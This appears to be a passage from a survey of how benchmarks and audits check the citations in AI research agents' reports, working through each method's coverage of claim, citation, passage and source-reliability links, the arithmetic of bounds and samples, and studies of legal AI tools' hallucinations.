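The last three benchmarks are from 2026. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed collection of web pages for each research task. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had agents audit hospital records with web search switched off. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, after the survey, compared reports that nine systems wrote on the same questions.

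### Eight methods, link by link

In this table, "tested" means the method produces a result on the link for every claim or citation it examines. "Partly" means it covers only selected claims, uses a proxy for the link, or includes the result only as part of another score.

| Benchmark or audit | Claim link | Citation link | Passage link | Reliability link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench (FACT) | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
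| ReportBench | Partly | Partly | Tested | Partly |
| DeepTRACE | Partly | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Onweller and colleagues | Not tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Partly | Not tested | Partly | Partly |
| DR³-Eval | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Partly |
| CompareDR | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| CliniCARE-Bench | Partly | Tested | Tested | Partly |

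All eight look at the passage link, and none fully tests reliability.

Some of the marks are debatable. DeepTRACE gets "not tested" for the citation link because Venkit and colleagues excluded URLs that led to paywalls or missing pages, and a test of that link should count missing pages. None of DeepTRACE's eight measures rates a source's reliability. The closest, source necessity, only counts how many sources an answer needs.

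Vykopal and colleagues score "partly" on the passage and reliability links because they checked statements against all the cited pages together and rated whole sites. Still, theirs is the only open-web audit of the eight to report how many statements a credible source supports.

### How FACT counts citations

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks at PhD level and scores each report in two ways. For overall quality, a judge model grades the report and a reference report on criteria written for the task. The score, called RACE, is

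RACE = 100 × report's grade / (report's grade + reference's grade)

so a report exactly as good as the reference scores 50. FACT, the measure for citations, has three steps.

1. A language model lists every statement that has a web link, together with the link. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps one.
2. A program downloads the text of each page.
3. A judge model decides whether the page supports the statement.

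FACT then reports two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of statement and link pairs that pass, and effective citations is the number that pass. The second number is there because a system could get perfect accuracy by citing one page correctly and nothing else. Here are two invented reports:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with a link | 20 | 100 |
| Of those, supported by the page | 18 | 70 |
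| Citation accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Effective citations | 18 | 70 |
| Statements without a link | 80 | 10 |

Report A is more accurate by FACT's measure, but four-fifths of its statements have no link. Neither the last row nor the quality of the source affects either score.

Ding and colleagues point out that a report can score well on RACE, which compares it with a reference report, even if a reader can't verify its individual citations.

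### ReportBench and the expert's reference list

ReportBench judges an agent's choice of literature against survey papers published by experts. For each survey, the benchmark's developers derived a research request that the survey would answer and gave that request to the agents.

ReportBench only partly tests the citation link. It compares the references in an agent's report with those in an expert-written survey. Suppose the survey cites 150 works and the report cites 30, of which 12 are also in the survey. The report's precision is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and its recall is 12 out of 150, or 8%. A fabricated reference lowers precision as much as a real paper that the survey doesn't cite, so precision alone doesn't show which references are fabricated.

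Comparing an agent's citations with the reference list of an expert-written survey is also an indirect test of source reliability. Experts usually leave out worthless papers, so a work on their list has passed some filter. But they also cite papers to criticize them, and citing a good study that came out after the survey counts against the agent. The list also can't show whether a paper is good evidence for the particular claim it's attached to.

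ReportBench checks cited and uncited statements differently. For a cited statement, a program retrieves the source and a judge model compares the two. For an uncited statement, models with web access look for evidence that it is true. Few other benchmarks check uncited statements. But a true statement passes even if the report gives the reader no source for it, so ReportBench accepts evidence the checker found in place of a citation the writer left out. CompareDR's instructions forbid a similar substitution.

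### Two verdicts on one claim

Wu and colleagues took 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from three existing benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench. They collected one report per task from each of the nine systems, 360 in all, and prepared 1,099 criteria that people reviewed before scoring. A judge model uses 776 of these to score reports individually on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other 323 to compare two reports on the same task.

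CompareDR, a 2026 benchmark, assesses both the quality of a report's sources and how well they support its claims, but it groups the two under one heading, Evidence. Evidence accounts for 144 of the benchmark's 1,099 criteria and 30% of a report's total score.

The judge doesn't check every citation. It works like this:

1. While scoring a report, the judge may request one narrow check per criterion, if the result could change the score. It has to quote the exact words in doubt.
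2. A program collects every link in the paragraph or table row that contains those words, and tries to open the pages.
3. A checking model gives a citation verdict, based only on the pages that the report cited, and a fact verdict, which can use all the evidence.
4. If the evidence is still too thin, a limited web search looks for more. The checker may then revise the fact verdict but not the citation verdict, which the instructions describe as "already frozen".
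5. The judge reconsiders its score, and may change it only if the new evidence alters a fact that its earlier reasoning relied on.

The citation verdict can be supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited. The fact verdict has the same options except the last. Applied to the invented claim that the hospital scheme cut waits by 30%, the rules would give these results:

| What the report cites | What the search finds | Citation verdict | Fact verdict |
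|---|---|---|---|
| The department's plan, where 30% is a target | The audit office's evaluation, which measured 30% | Insufficient material | Supported |
| The vendor's brochure, which states 30% | An evaluation that measured 10% | Supported | Contradicted |
| A page that no longer opens | The audit office's evaluation | Insufficient material | Supported |
| Nothing | The audit office's evaluation | Not cited | Supported |

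The top row shows why evidence found later must not change the citation verdict. A reader who follows the link finds a plan with a target in it. If the checker could mark that citation as good after finding better evidence elsewhere, the report would get credit for a document its writer never mentioned. A system could then attach any link to a true statement without being penalized. Keeping the verdict on the citation separate from the verdict on the claim also protects the writer from a checker that treats a claim as false because its citation is bad.

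The checker uses the label "insufficient material" both when it reads a page and finds nothing about the claim and when it can't open the page. It also writes a note on the limits of its evidence, but anyone counting only the labels would mix failed citations with unresolved ones.

Wu and colleagues describe three real cases. In one, Gemini's report on removing alcohol from wine gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study it cited was about GoLo, a different process with no moving parts. The judge lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3. In another, the task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report relied on a study dated only "2024". The journal's record gave its publication date as 27 September, and the score again fell from 4 to 3. In the third case, official software documentation confirmed a technical explanation, and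 the score rose from 4 to 5.

These cases show that the procedure can find real faults, but there is no evidence yet that it improves the overall scores. A reviewer from the project team compared 80 pairs of reports without seeing the judge's opinion. The method agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs, whether or not it used the results of the checks. This is a fairly weak test of citation checking, because the reviewer chose between two reports after reading them, and that choice might not change if a cited study is about a different machine.

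The other test, by Wu and colleagues, has a similar problem. They had an AI system make 120 edited versions of reports, some better, some worse and some equivalent, but the edits mostly left the factual material unchanged. On the 18 judgments about evidence, the full method was right 8 times and a simpler one 9 times.

CompareDR's biggest limit as an audit is that it deliberately checks only some of a report's citations. Under its instructions, the judge may not request a citation audit of the whole report, and a narrow check doesn't certify the rest. CompareDR then merges the two verdicts into the Evidence score, and Wu and colleagues don't report how many checked citations failed.

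### What fixed collections can test

For each of their 100 tasks, Xie and colleagues replace the open web with web pages collected in advance, which they sorted into three groups. Supportive pages contain the evidence needed to answer the question. Distractors look relevant but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. Noise pages come from searches on related but misleading keywords. The largest collections average about 465 pages per task. The researchers wrote each question after choosing the evidence for it, so they knew which documents a good report had to use.

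Two of their measures concern citations:

citation coverage = required documents that the report cites / all required documents

factual accuracy = claim and source pairs where the source supports the claim / all such pairs

The page labels would make a good test of source reliability, but neither citation coverage nor factual accuracy uses them to penalize a bad source. Suppose a task requires four documents. A report cites all four, then adds six claims copied faithfully from distractor pages, which it also cites. Its citation coverage is 100% because the formula ignores extra citations, and its factual accuracy is 100% because each distractor supports the claim copied from it. An audit could catch this by also measuring the share of citations that lead to distractors.

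The distractors do affect the scores indirectly. When Xie and colleagues removed them from a sample of 20 tasks, every model did better. As the collections grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's citation coverage fell from 64.7% to 48.5%, while its factual accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 82.1%. The agent missed more of the documents it needed, but most of what it cited still supported its claims.

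CliniCARE-Bench comes closer to testing the full chain, in a setting where every source is already on file. Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 systems 750 cases based on anonymized records from one academic medical center. In one type of case, the question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's records and a fixed set of policy documents, then answers yes, no or "indeterminate", with separate "indeterminate" answers for missing data and medical ambiguity.

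Several checks then apply to the agent's report:

- A program tests whether the record numbers in the report appear in the evidence that the agent retrieved during that run. This is stricter than asking whether the record exists.
- It also tests whether each policy citation names a real document and a valid range of lines.
- A judge model splits the report into single clinical claims and decides whether the cited evidence supports each one. A claim with no usable citation doesn't count as supported.
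- For policy citations that resolve, the judge decides whether the passage supports the claim.
- A program compares the policy documents that the report cites with a list of those that govern the case.

The last check tests whether a source is reliable for a particular claim. A report on the kidney case might cite a sepsis standard with a citation that resolves and quote it accurately, even though the standard has no authority over the question. The benchmark has an answer key for this check because clinicians helped specify between one and four governing documents for each type of case.

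The clinicians also listed forbidden shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. These rules amount to judgments about which records are good evidence for which conclusions.

Even so, reliability is marked "partly". The list of governing documents applies to the whole report, and the shortcuts apply to the whole investigation, so neither shows whether the source behind each claim is reliable.

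### Why so few methods cover the whole chain

Most subjects an agent might research, including outpatient software, have no agreed answer key for source reliability. CliniCARE-Bench has one because medical bodies issue standards and clinicians can say which standard applies. CompareDR's results suggest that reliability is hard to judge without a key. Its judge agreed with the human reviewer on 79% of pairs for reasoning but only 59% for evidence, the lowest of the five dimensions. The evidence dimension combines support for claims with source quality, so the figure doesn't show which of the two caused the disagreement.

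In benchmarks with fixed collections, people assess or choose the sources before the agent starts. Xie and colleagues had people decide which pages were supportive, and Chatrath and colleagues chose the policy documents. An agent in either benchmark can still pick badly, but only among pages that somebody has already examined. On the open web, it also has to judge sites that no one has classified.

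Agents that use the live web sometimes can't read a page. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) check agents' logs for failures that include dead pages and anti-scraping blocks. Examples of blocks are "403 Forbidden" errors and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. They classify dead pages and blocks as system errors so that nobody mistakes them for bad reasoning.

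An auditor's program faces the same barriers to opening pages as the agent, as the unreadable links in the DeepTRACE audit showed. Under CompareDR's instructions, a failure to open a page isn't evidence against the claim, but Wu and colleagues found that the checks had sometimes lowered scores because a page couldn't be opened.

The number of checks required is also an obstacle. Venkit and colleagues compared every statement with every listed source, which would take 4,000 checks for a report with 100 statements and 40 sources.

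CompareDR checks only selected claims, but its recorded requests still used 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. That total excludes 1,422 requests with no usage record. About 300,000 tokens per report went to verification, and most of the rest went to comparing reports. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 36 pairs per task with nine systems to 153 with 18. Investigating who published each source, and how they knew, would require additional work.

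Finally, benchmark builders usually want one score per system so that they can rank the systems. CompareDR turns its verdicts into scores from 1 to 5, averages those for Evidence, and then ranks systems by a weighted total. A reader of the ranking can't tell whether a system lost points for dead links, wrong passages or weak sources. This reason seems weaker than the others, because builders can report their measures separately, as DeepTRACE does with its eight and Chatrath and colleagues do with theirs.

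### The case for narrow tests

Benchmark builders can reasonably defend limited coverage because a test on a fixed collection gives nearly the same result when repeated. When Xie and colleagues ran three of their models three times each, the standard deviations of the total scores were between 0.8 and 1.4 points. Search results on the live web change from week to week, so two systems tested months apart don't take quite the same test.

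A narrow test can also show which part of a system fails. Xie and colleagues removed the supportive pages from the collection, which no one can do on the open web, and agents then did about as badly as with no collection at all. The score therefore depends on finding those pages.

CliniCARE-Bench similarly distinguishes between searching the right records and reporting what they contain. An agent can query every required source and still leave out the finding that its answer depends on, and a single score for evidence would hide that omission.

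The defense depends on fixed collections behaving like the web, and the evidence for that is mixed. Xie and colleagues reran two models on some of the English tasks with live search. The average scores hardly changed, from 48.3 to 48.0 for Qwen3-235B and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Citation coverage fell only from 50.4% to 49.0% for Gemini, but it fell from 36.3% to 28.0% for Qwen, the largest change on any measure for either model. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe citation coverage as particularly consistent between the two settings. Qwen's average barely changed because gains on other measures offset the drop.

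Chatrath and colleagues cite earlier work on clinical agents in which better component scores didn't reliably lead to more accurate answers. They take this as a reason to report each dimension separately, but it is equally a reason to test the dimensions together.

Their own results support that. The 16 systems answered between 65.3% and 76.1% of cases correctly. Counting only correct answers where the agent had used no forbidden shortcut lowered the scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking. Separate averages for accuracy and shortcuts couldn't have shown how often wrong answers and forbidden shortcuts occurred in the same case.

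### Does the survey's statement hold?

Every link in the table has at least a partial test, and the citation and passage links have thorough tests. Other 2026 benchmarks, such as SourceBench and ICBCBench, also cover sources.

Ding and colleagues' claim is about a stricter kind of audit, one that follows the chain from end to end. Such an audit has to judge the same claims at every step. If 90% of links pass in one set of reports and 70% of passages pass in another, those rates don't show how many claims pass both checks.

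By this standard the statement holds for all eight methods, but some of them do more than it suggests. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues had contractors judge passage support and source reliability together, by hand, on the same claims. Vykopal and colleagues did this in 2025 with a judge model and site ratings. CliniCARE-Bench tests the claim, citation and passage links together on individual claims, then judges the choice of policy documents for the report as a whole. CompareDR covers all four links on the open web, but only for claims that the judge selects, and without a separate verdict on the source.

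None of these eight methods gives every claim in a report its own verdict on all four links. A benchmark outside this survey might do so. Wu and colleagues alone cite about a dozen others for research reports.

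## What can an audit of only some links establish?

A grounding chain is broken if any of its links is broken. If 70% of a report's claims pass the check on the cited passage, at most 70% can have an intact chain, no matter how good the sources are. The pass rate for any link is therefore an upper limit on the share of claims with intact chains, even if the audit tests no other link. The minimum share is harder to establish, and separate pass rates for each link are seldom enough to do it.

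### Upper and lower limits

Suppose an auditor checks 100 claims, each with one citation. Five citations give the wrong author or year but still lead to a document, so the auditor can check the other two links for all 100 claims. The citation link passes for 95 claims, the passage link for 70 and the reliability link for 80.

The auditor publishes only these totals, so a reader can't work out exactly how many claims passed all three checks. That number depends on how much the failures overlap.

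| Where the 5, 30 and 20 failures fall | Broken chains | Intact chains |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 and the 20 all fall among the 30 | 30 | 70 |
| No claim fails more than one check | 55 | 45 |

The share of intact chains therefore lies between 45% and 70%. For any number of links, the rule is

1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ share intact ≤ lowest pass rate

with zero as the lower limit if the sum exceeds 1. The lower limit falls quickly as links are added. Four links that each pass 90% of the time guarantee that 60% of chains are intact, but four that each pass 75% of the time guarantee nothing.

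Multiplying the three rates instead gives 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80, or 53%. That is correct if the failures are independent, meaning that failing one check makes a claim no more or less likely to fail another. Otherwise it could be correct only by coincidence.

Passage failures and reliability failures may coincide more often or less often than they would if they were independent. A system that searches carelessly may both pick a bad source and misread it, so the failures fall on the same claims and more claims pass both checks than multiplication predicts. But weak sources can also be the easiest to match. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims cite vendors' brochures and 80 cite proper evaluations. All 20 brochure claims pass the passage check because the brochures state their results without qualification. Only 50 of the other 80 pass, because the report leaves out conditions given in the evaluations.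 The totals are again 70 for the passage link and 80 for reliability, but only 50 claims pass both checks, whereas multiplication predicts 56.

If the auditor doesn't test reliability, the upper limit stays at 70% and the lower limit falls to zero, since every source might be unreliable. The auditor can still report that between 65% and 70% of claims pass both the citation and passage checks, but this narrow range doesn't account for source reliability.

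In a test of 14 models, Onweller and colleagues ran three checks on the same pairs of sentence and citation. For Claude Opus 4.5, 98.7% of links worked, 95.7% of pages were relevant and 76.8% supported the claim, so between 71.2% and 76.8% of the pairs must have passed all three checks. The true share is probably near the top of that range, because a page that supports a claim must have opened and is usually on the right topic. But the researchers didn't test source reliability, so the share that would pass every check in the chain could be anywhere from 0% to 76.8%.

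All these limits assume that the verdicts are right, so an auditor should correct the pass rates for judge error before calculating the limits.

### When pass rates can be multiplied

Multiplication is exact, with no assumption about independence, if the auditor measures each rate only among the claims that passed the earlier checks. Here is an audit of 200 claims done that way:

| Check | Claims that reach it | Claims that pass | Pass rate |
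|---|---|---|---|
| Citation link | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Passage link | 190 | 152 | 80% |
| Reliability link | 152 | 114 | 75% |

The product 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 is 57%, the same as 114 of 200 claims. The two must agree because each row starts with the number of claims that passed the row above, so the intermediate counts cancel. Auditors often end up with rates like these because they can't look for a passage in a fabricated document.

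Published rates often lack a clear denominator. The 75% in the last row covers only supported claims. If the 48 claims that failed earlier cited mostly reliable sources, the share of reliable sources in the whole report would be higher than 75%, and multiplying that share by the other two rates would give the wrong answer.

Multiplying the rates for two links can also mislead when one rate counts sources and the other counts statements. In the study of chat assistants by Vykopal and colleagues, 71.4% of GPT-5's rated sources were credible, and the cited sources supported 84.5% of its statements. Multiplying these rates gives 60%, but when the researchers measured it directly, 75.5% of statements had support from a credible source. The product is too low largely because GPT-5 cited many sources, and a statement needed only one credible source to support it.

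### Sources that nobody could open

Suppose a report has 1,000 citations, and the auditor can't open the documents cited in 150 of them (15%). The auditor reads the other 850 and finds that 595 (70%) support their claims. The overall support rate is then between 59.5%, if none of the unopened documents supports its claim, and 74.5%, if all of them do.

An auditor who reports "70%" assumes that the unopened documents resemble the opened ones, but they may not. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 168,021 links that three models had given in answers to experts' questions. Websites refused the checking program access to 6.6–17.0% of the links, depending on the model. Most of those sites belonged to academic publishers or other academic services, such as ScienceDirect and ResearchGate. An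 automated audit can therefore miss many of the sources that a reader would most want checked.

The way an auditor counts blocked pages can greatly change the result. Reddit posts made up 18.2% of the links from GPT-5.1, and Reddit blocks most automated checks. Rao and colleagues opened some of the posts by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as working, which gave a dead-link rate of 8.5% for the model. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

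The best remedy is to follow up a sample of the missing cases. Rao and colleagues used a full browser to retry 600 links that their program couldn't classify, and found that 89% were live or merely blocked to programs. In the example with 150 unopened documents, the auditor might get a random sample of 30 through a library. If 18 of the 30 support their claims, the 95% interval for the unopened group runs from about 42% to 75%. Taking the 595 supported citations as settled, the overall rate then lies between about 66% and 71%, a range a third as wide as the original.

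It is easy to mistake an estimate for a lower limit. On a second set of questions, Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated, depending on the model. They call a dead link "hallucinated" if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, has no copy of it. These rates are reasonable estimates but not lower limits, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it also counts as hallucinated, which raises the rate. Rao and colleagues describe the rates as conservative lower limits, partly because they set blocked pages aside, but their own check found that 99.7% of blocked pages were live, so setting them aside can have hidden very few hallucinated links.

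### What a sample can rule out

If an auditor checks 60 claims picked at random from a large collection and finds no failures, up to about 5% of the collection could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of drawing 60 sound claims would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or a little under 5%. When a sample has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 claims.

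This arithmetic treats the claims as independent, but errors in the same report are often related, because one misread document can spoil several sentences. To measure the error rate of each agent in a research system, Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 questions, or about 200 sentences for each agent. If results from the same question had a correlation of only 0.1, those 200 sentences would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. It is usually better to check a few claims from each of many reports than many claims from a few.

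A small audit of whole chains can be more useful than a very large audit of separate links. Suppose an auditor runs all the checks on 60 claims and finds 32 intact chains. The estimate is 53%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 65%. That interval is roughly as wide as the range from 45% to 70% in the first example, but it comes from sampling error, so checking 240 claims would halve it. The range in the first example would stay the same even if the separate pass rates came from a million claims.

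### Joining results from different studies

So far, all the rates have described the same claims. Readers more often have one study of citations and another of sources, and want to combine them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two inferences can each be justified while the inference that joins them is not. He writes it as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

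where Warr(C) means that the evidence for inference C is good enough for its declared use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making inference C₁ first and then C₂ from its result.

Before joining two studies, Reynolds would compare them on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If they differ on any of these, joining them requires separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. He is writing about how benchmark scores relate to professional work, but the comparison applies equally to citation audits. Suppose a reader multiplies the 58.8% of citations that supported their claims in GPT-5.2's reports by the 71.4% of GPT-5's sources that were credible, and concludes that about 42% of "GPT-5's claims" have good support.

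| | Study of citations (Onweller and colleagues) | Study of sources (Vykopal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-5.2 with search tools the researchers supplied | GPT-5 on its public website |
| Population | Sentence and citation pairs from research reports | Sources cited in conversations about debunked claims |
| Conditions | Instructions set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching | Users posed as fact-checkers or as believers |
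| Outcome | The page supports the sentence | A rating service or the researchers consider the site credible |
| Period | 2026 | 2025 |

The studies differ on all five points, so the 42% doesn't describe any tested system. The upper and lower limits from the first example don't apply, because they hold only when the rates concern the same claims. The reader can only report the two results side by side.

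Reynolds gives an example in which two good test results don't show that the reviewed drafts are sound. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate test, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. The tool might still fail to find the controlling case, the one that settles the question, for 20% of requests. Neither test would detect this, because the first didn't involve searching and the second counted only fabricated citations. One in five of the final documents would then have a serious defect, even though both results were true.

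Even when studies match on all five points, their results can't always be combined. Suppose that systems with high benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and that lawyers catch 90% of defects across all drafts. If the high-scoring systems mostly leave out important cases, the low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, and omissions are harder to catch, lawyers will catch fewer than 90% of the defects in the high-scoring systems' drafts. The same problem arose in the brochure example, where 80% of sources were reliable across the whole report, but only 50 of the 70 claims that had passed the passage check (71%) had reliable sources.

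A critic could reply that this is obvious or that measurement theory already covers it, and Reynolds largely accepts the second point. Michael Kane's account of test validity requires evidence for every assumption in an argument, including those that connect one study to another. Reynolds adds a procedure for finding those assumptions when different people ran the studies. He also observes that the familiar rule about a chain's weakest link applies only if the links are connected. He hasn't shown that evaluators who use his procedure make better decisions, and he calls for studies to test this.

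### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Reynolds's main example is legal research, where the gap between a component and a finished product had already caused trouble. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI tool, and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content from its Westlaw database. Both companies reasoned that a tool that retrieves documents from an authoritative collection would give answers those documents support, but neither published evidence that it does.

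In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI legal research tools on 202 questions that they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation to show that they hadn't chosen them after seeing the answers. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported its main points. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no citations for its main points.

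| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, and it changes the ranking. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often across all the questions. But Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or badly sourced.

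Magesh and colleagues explain that the LexisNexis slogan could be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. An audit that checked only whether the citation linked to a real case would have passed this answer.

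Checking only the citations can also make a tool look better than it is. Magesh and colleagues saw the Westlaw tool repeat propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be false lose their citations, and an auditor who checks only the remaining citations will miss them.

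*Hallucination-Free* (2025), the version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, specifies that the study's graders judged citations only in correct answers, so the results don't show how often citations failed across all answers. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the preprint says the results don't estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tested products appear to be older versions. In Reynolds's terms, the period has changed, so applying the 2024 rates to a 2026 product requires new evidence.

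Reynolds treats the high rate of incomplete answers as an example of omission, like the tool that fails to find the controlling case. The comparison seems loose, because a lawyer can tell from a refusal that the work isn't done but has no such warning when a fluent memo omits the controlling case.

He then describes how a firm could test a tool properly, using invented results. An employment-law group in Ontario wants the tool to draft one-page memos on two kinds of question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. The test uses 200 past requests of each kind. For each request, two lawyers list the controlling authorities before they see the tool's memo. A memo is defective if a citation leads nowhere, a passage doesn't support the proposition it's cited for, or an authority on the list is missing. Lawyers review every draft, and other people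 score the memos before and after the review. The firm will accept a defect rate below 3%, but no dead citations. It repeats the test with irrelevant but similar-looking cases added to the search results.

| Request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% limit on the final defect rate | Is the rate below 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
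| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The first row has no dead citations after review, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the second row, 200 requests are too few to rule out a true rate of defective final memos above 3%, although the observed rate is 1%.

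The invented results also show that combining results from different kinds of memo can give a badly wrong estimate. Review cut the number of defective termination memos from 38 to 1. Someone who assumed that review works equally well on notice memos would expect one or two of the 52 defective drafts to get through, but 18 did.

The firm's study provides direct evidence from the intended setting, which makes the longer argument from a benchmark unnecessary. Reynolds calls this replacement. The study doesn't confirm that the underlying model reasons well about law, but the firm doesn't need it to. An organization that relies on AI-written research could do the equivalent by auditing a sample of its own reports instead of combining published rates from other people's.

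### Which sentence does each partial audit justify?

The numbers in this table are invented, and most follow the earlier examples.

| What the auditor tested | A justified sentence | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Claim link | "90% of the claims that need a citation have one." | "90% of the claims have evidence behind them." |
| Citation link | "95% of the citations lead to the documents they name." | "95% of the citations are accurate." |
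| Passage link, where the document opened | "Of the citations we could open, 70% support their claims." | "70% of the report's claims have support." |
| Reliability link, by site rating | "80% of the cited sources are on sites with a credible rating." | "80% of the claims rest on good evidence." |
| Citation and passage links on the same claims | "At most 70% of the claims have an intact chain." | "At least 65% of the claims have an intact chain." |
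| Passage link for system A, reliability link for system B | "A passed 70% of its passage checks, and B passed 80% of its reliability checks." | "About 56% of these systems' claims have an intact chain." |
| All four links on 60 random claims, with no failures | "The failure rate is probably below 5%." | "None of the claims is faulty." |
| The 20 most suspicious claims, of which 8 failed | "At least eight claims are faulty." | "40% of the claims are faulty." |

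An editor might produce several of the sentences on the right by shortening the ones beside them. Cutting "Of the citations we could open" as a minor detail, for example, would extend the claim to documents that the auditor never read.

### What a full-chain audit leaves open

Even if every claim in a report passes all four checks, the report can mislead by leaving things out. Suppose it makes ten claims about the hospital scheme, all from the audit office's favorable evaluation, and never mentions a second, equally careful evaluation that found no effect. All ten claims pass the checks, but an auditor who starts from the claims in the report has no reason to look for the second evaluation.

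Sometimes the cited document contains the contrary evidence. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down. An auditor who reads beyond the sentences that describe the law should catch this during the passage check.

When the evidence is in another document, the auditor needs a list of what the report should have covered, preferably one made without seeing the report. The two lawyers in Reynolds's example write such a list. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research agents, distinguishes whether reported claims have support from whether relevant information is missing. Its questions and scoring criteria come from the same structured map of a subject, and a judge model scores how broadly and deeply each report covers its part of the map. A report can't get a high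 coverage score just by being careful about the few things it mentions. But somebody has to build the map first, and a report can omit a finding that isn't on the map without affecting its score.

A full-chain audit also doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from the claims. A report might establish that waits fell at 12 hospitals and that the software costs €40,000 a year, then recommend it to every hospital in the country. Even if both claims have excellent sources, the recommendation still depends on whether other hospitals resemble those 12 and what else they could do with the money.

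Some of the claims may also be false, because even good sources contain errors. This matters most when a conclusion depends on several claims. If it depends on five, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77% if the errors are independent. If they aren't, the chance is between 75% and 95%, by the same reasoning that gave limits for intact chains.

### Are partial audits worth doing?

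An audit that skips reliability can't rule out that every chain is broken. It is still worth running, because many practical questions don't require a lower limit on the number of intact chains.

A partial audit can refute a claim. One bad answer disproves "100% hallucination-free", so it didn't matter for that purpose that Magesh and colleagues used unusually hard questions. A partial audit can also settle a decision early, because the share of chains that pass one check is an upper limit on the share that are intact. An organization that requires 80% of chains to be intact can reject a system that passes only 70% of its passage checks before anyone checks whether its sources are reliable.

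Partial audits can also compare systems on the link they test. In Onweller and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly better than GPT-5 Mini at citing pages that support its claims (76.8% against 38.9%). Whether Claude also had more intact chains depends on how reliable the sources are. GPT-5 Mini's share of intact chains can't exceed 38.9%, so Claude is certainly ahead if at least 51% of its supported claims cite reliable sources. A fairly small check of Claude's sources could show whether it meets that threshold.

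Partial audits may be most useful to developers, because testing one link between claim and source can show what to repair. Rao and colleagues found that when four of OpenAI's search models gave dead URLs, a web archive had never held copies of the pages, which suggests that the models had invented the addresses. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% of the dead URLs had once worked. The repair for invented URLs is to restrict models to addresses they have retrieved, and the repair for outdated ones is a fresher search index.

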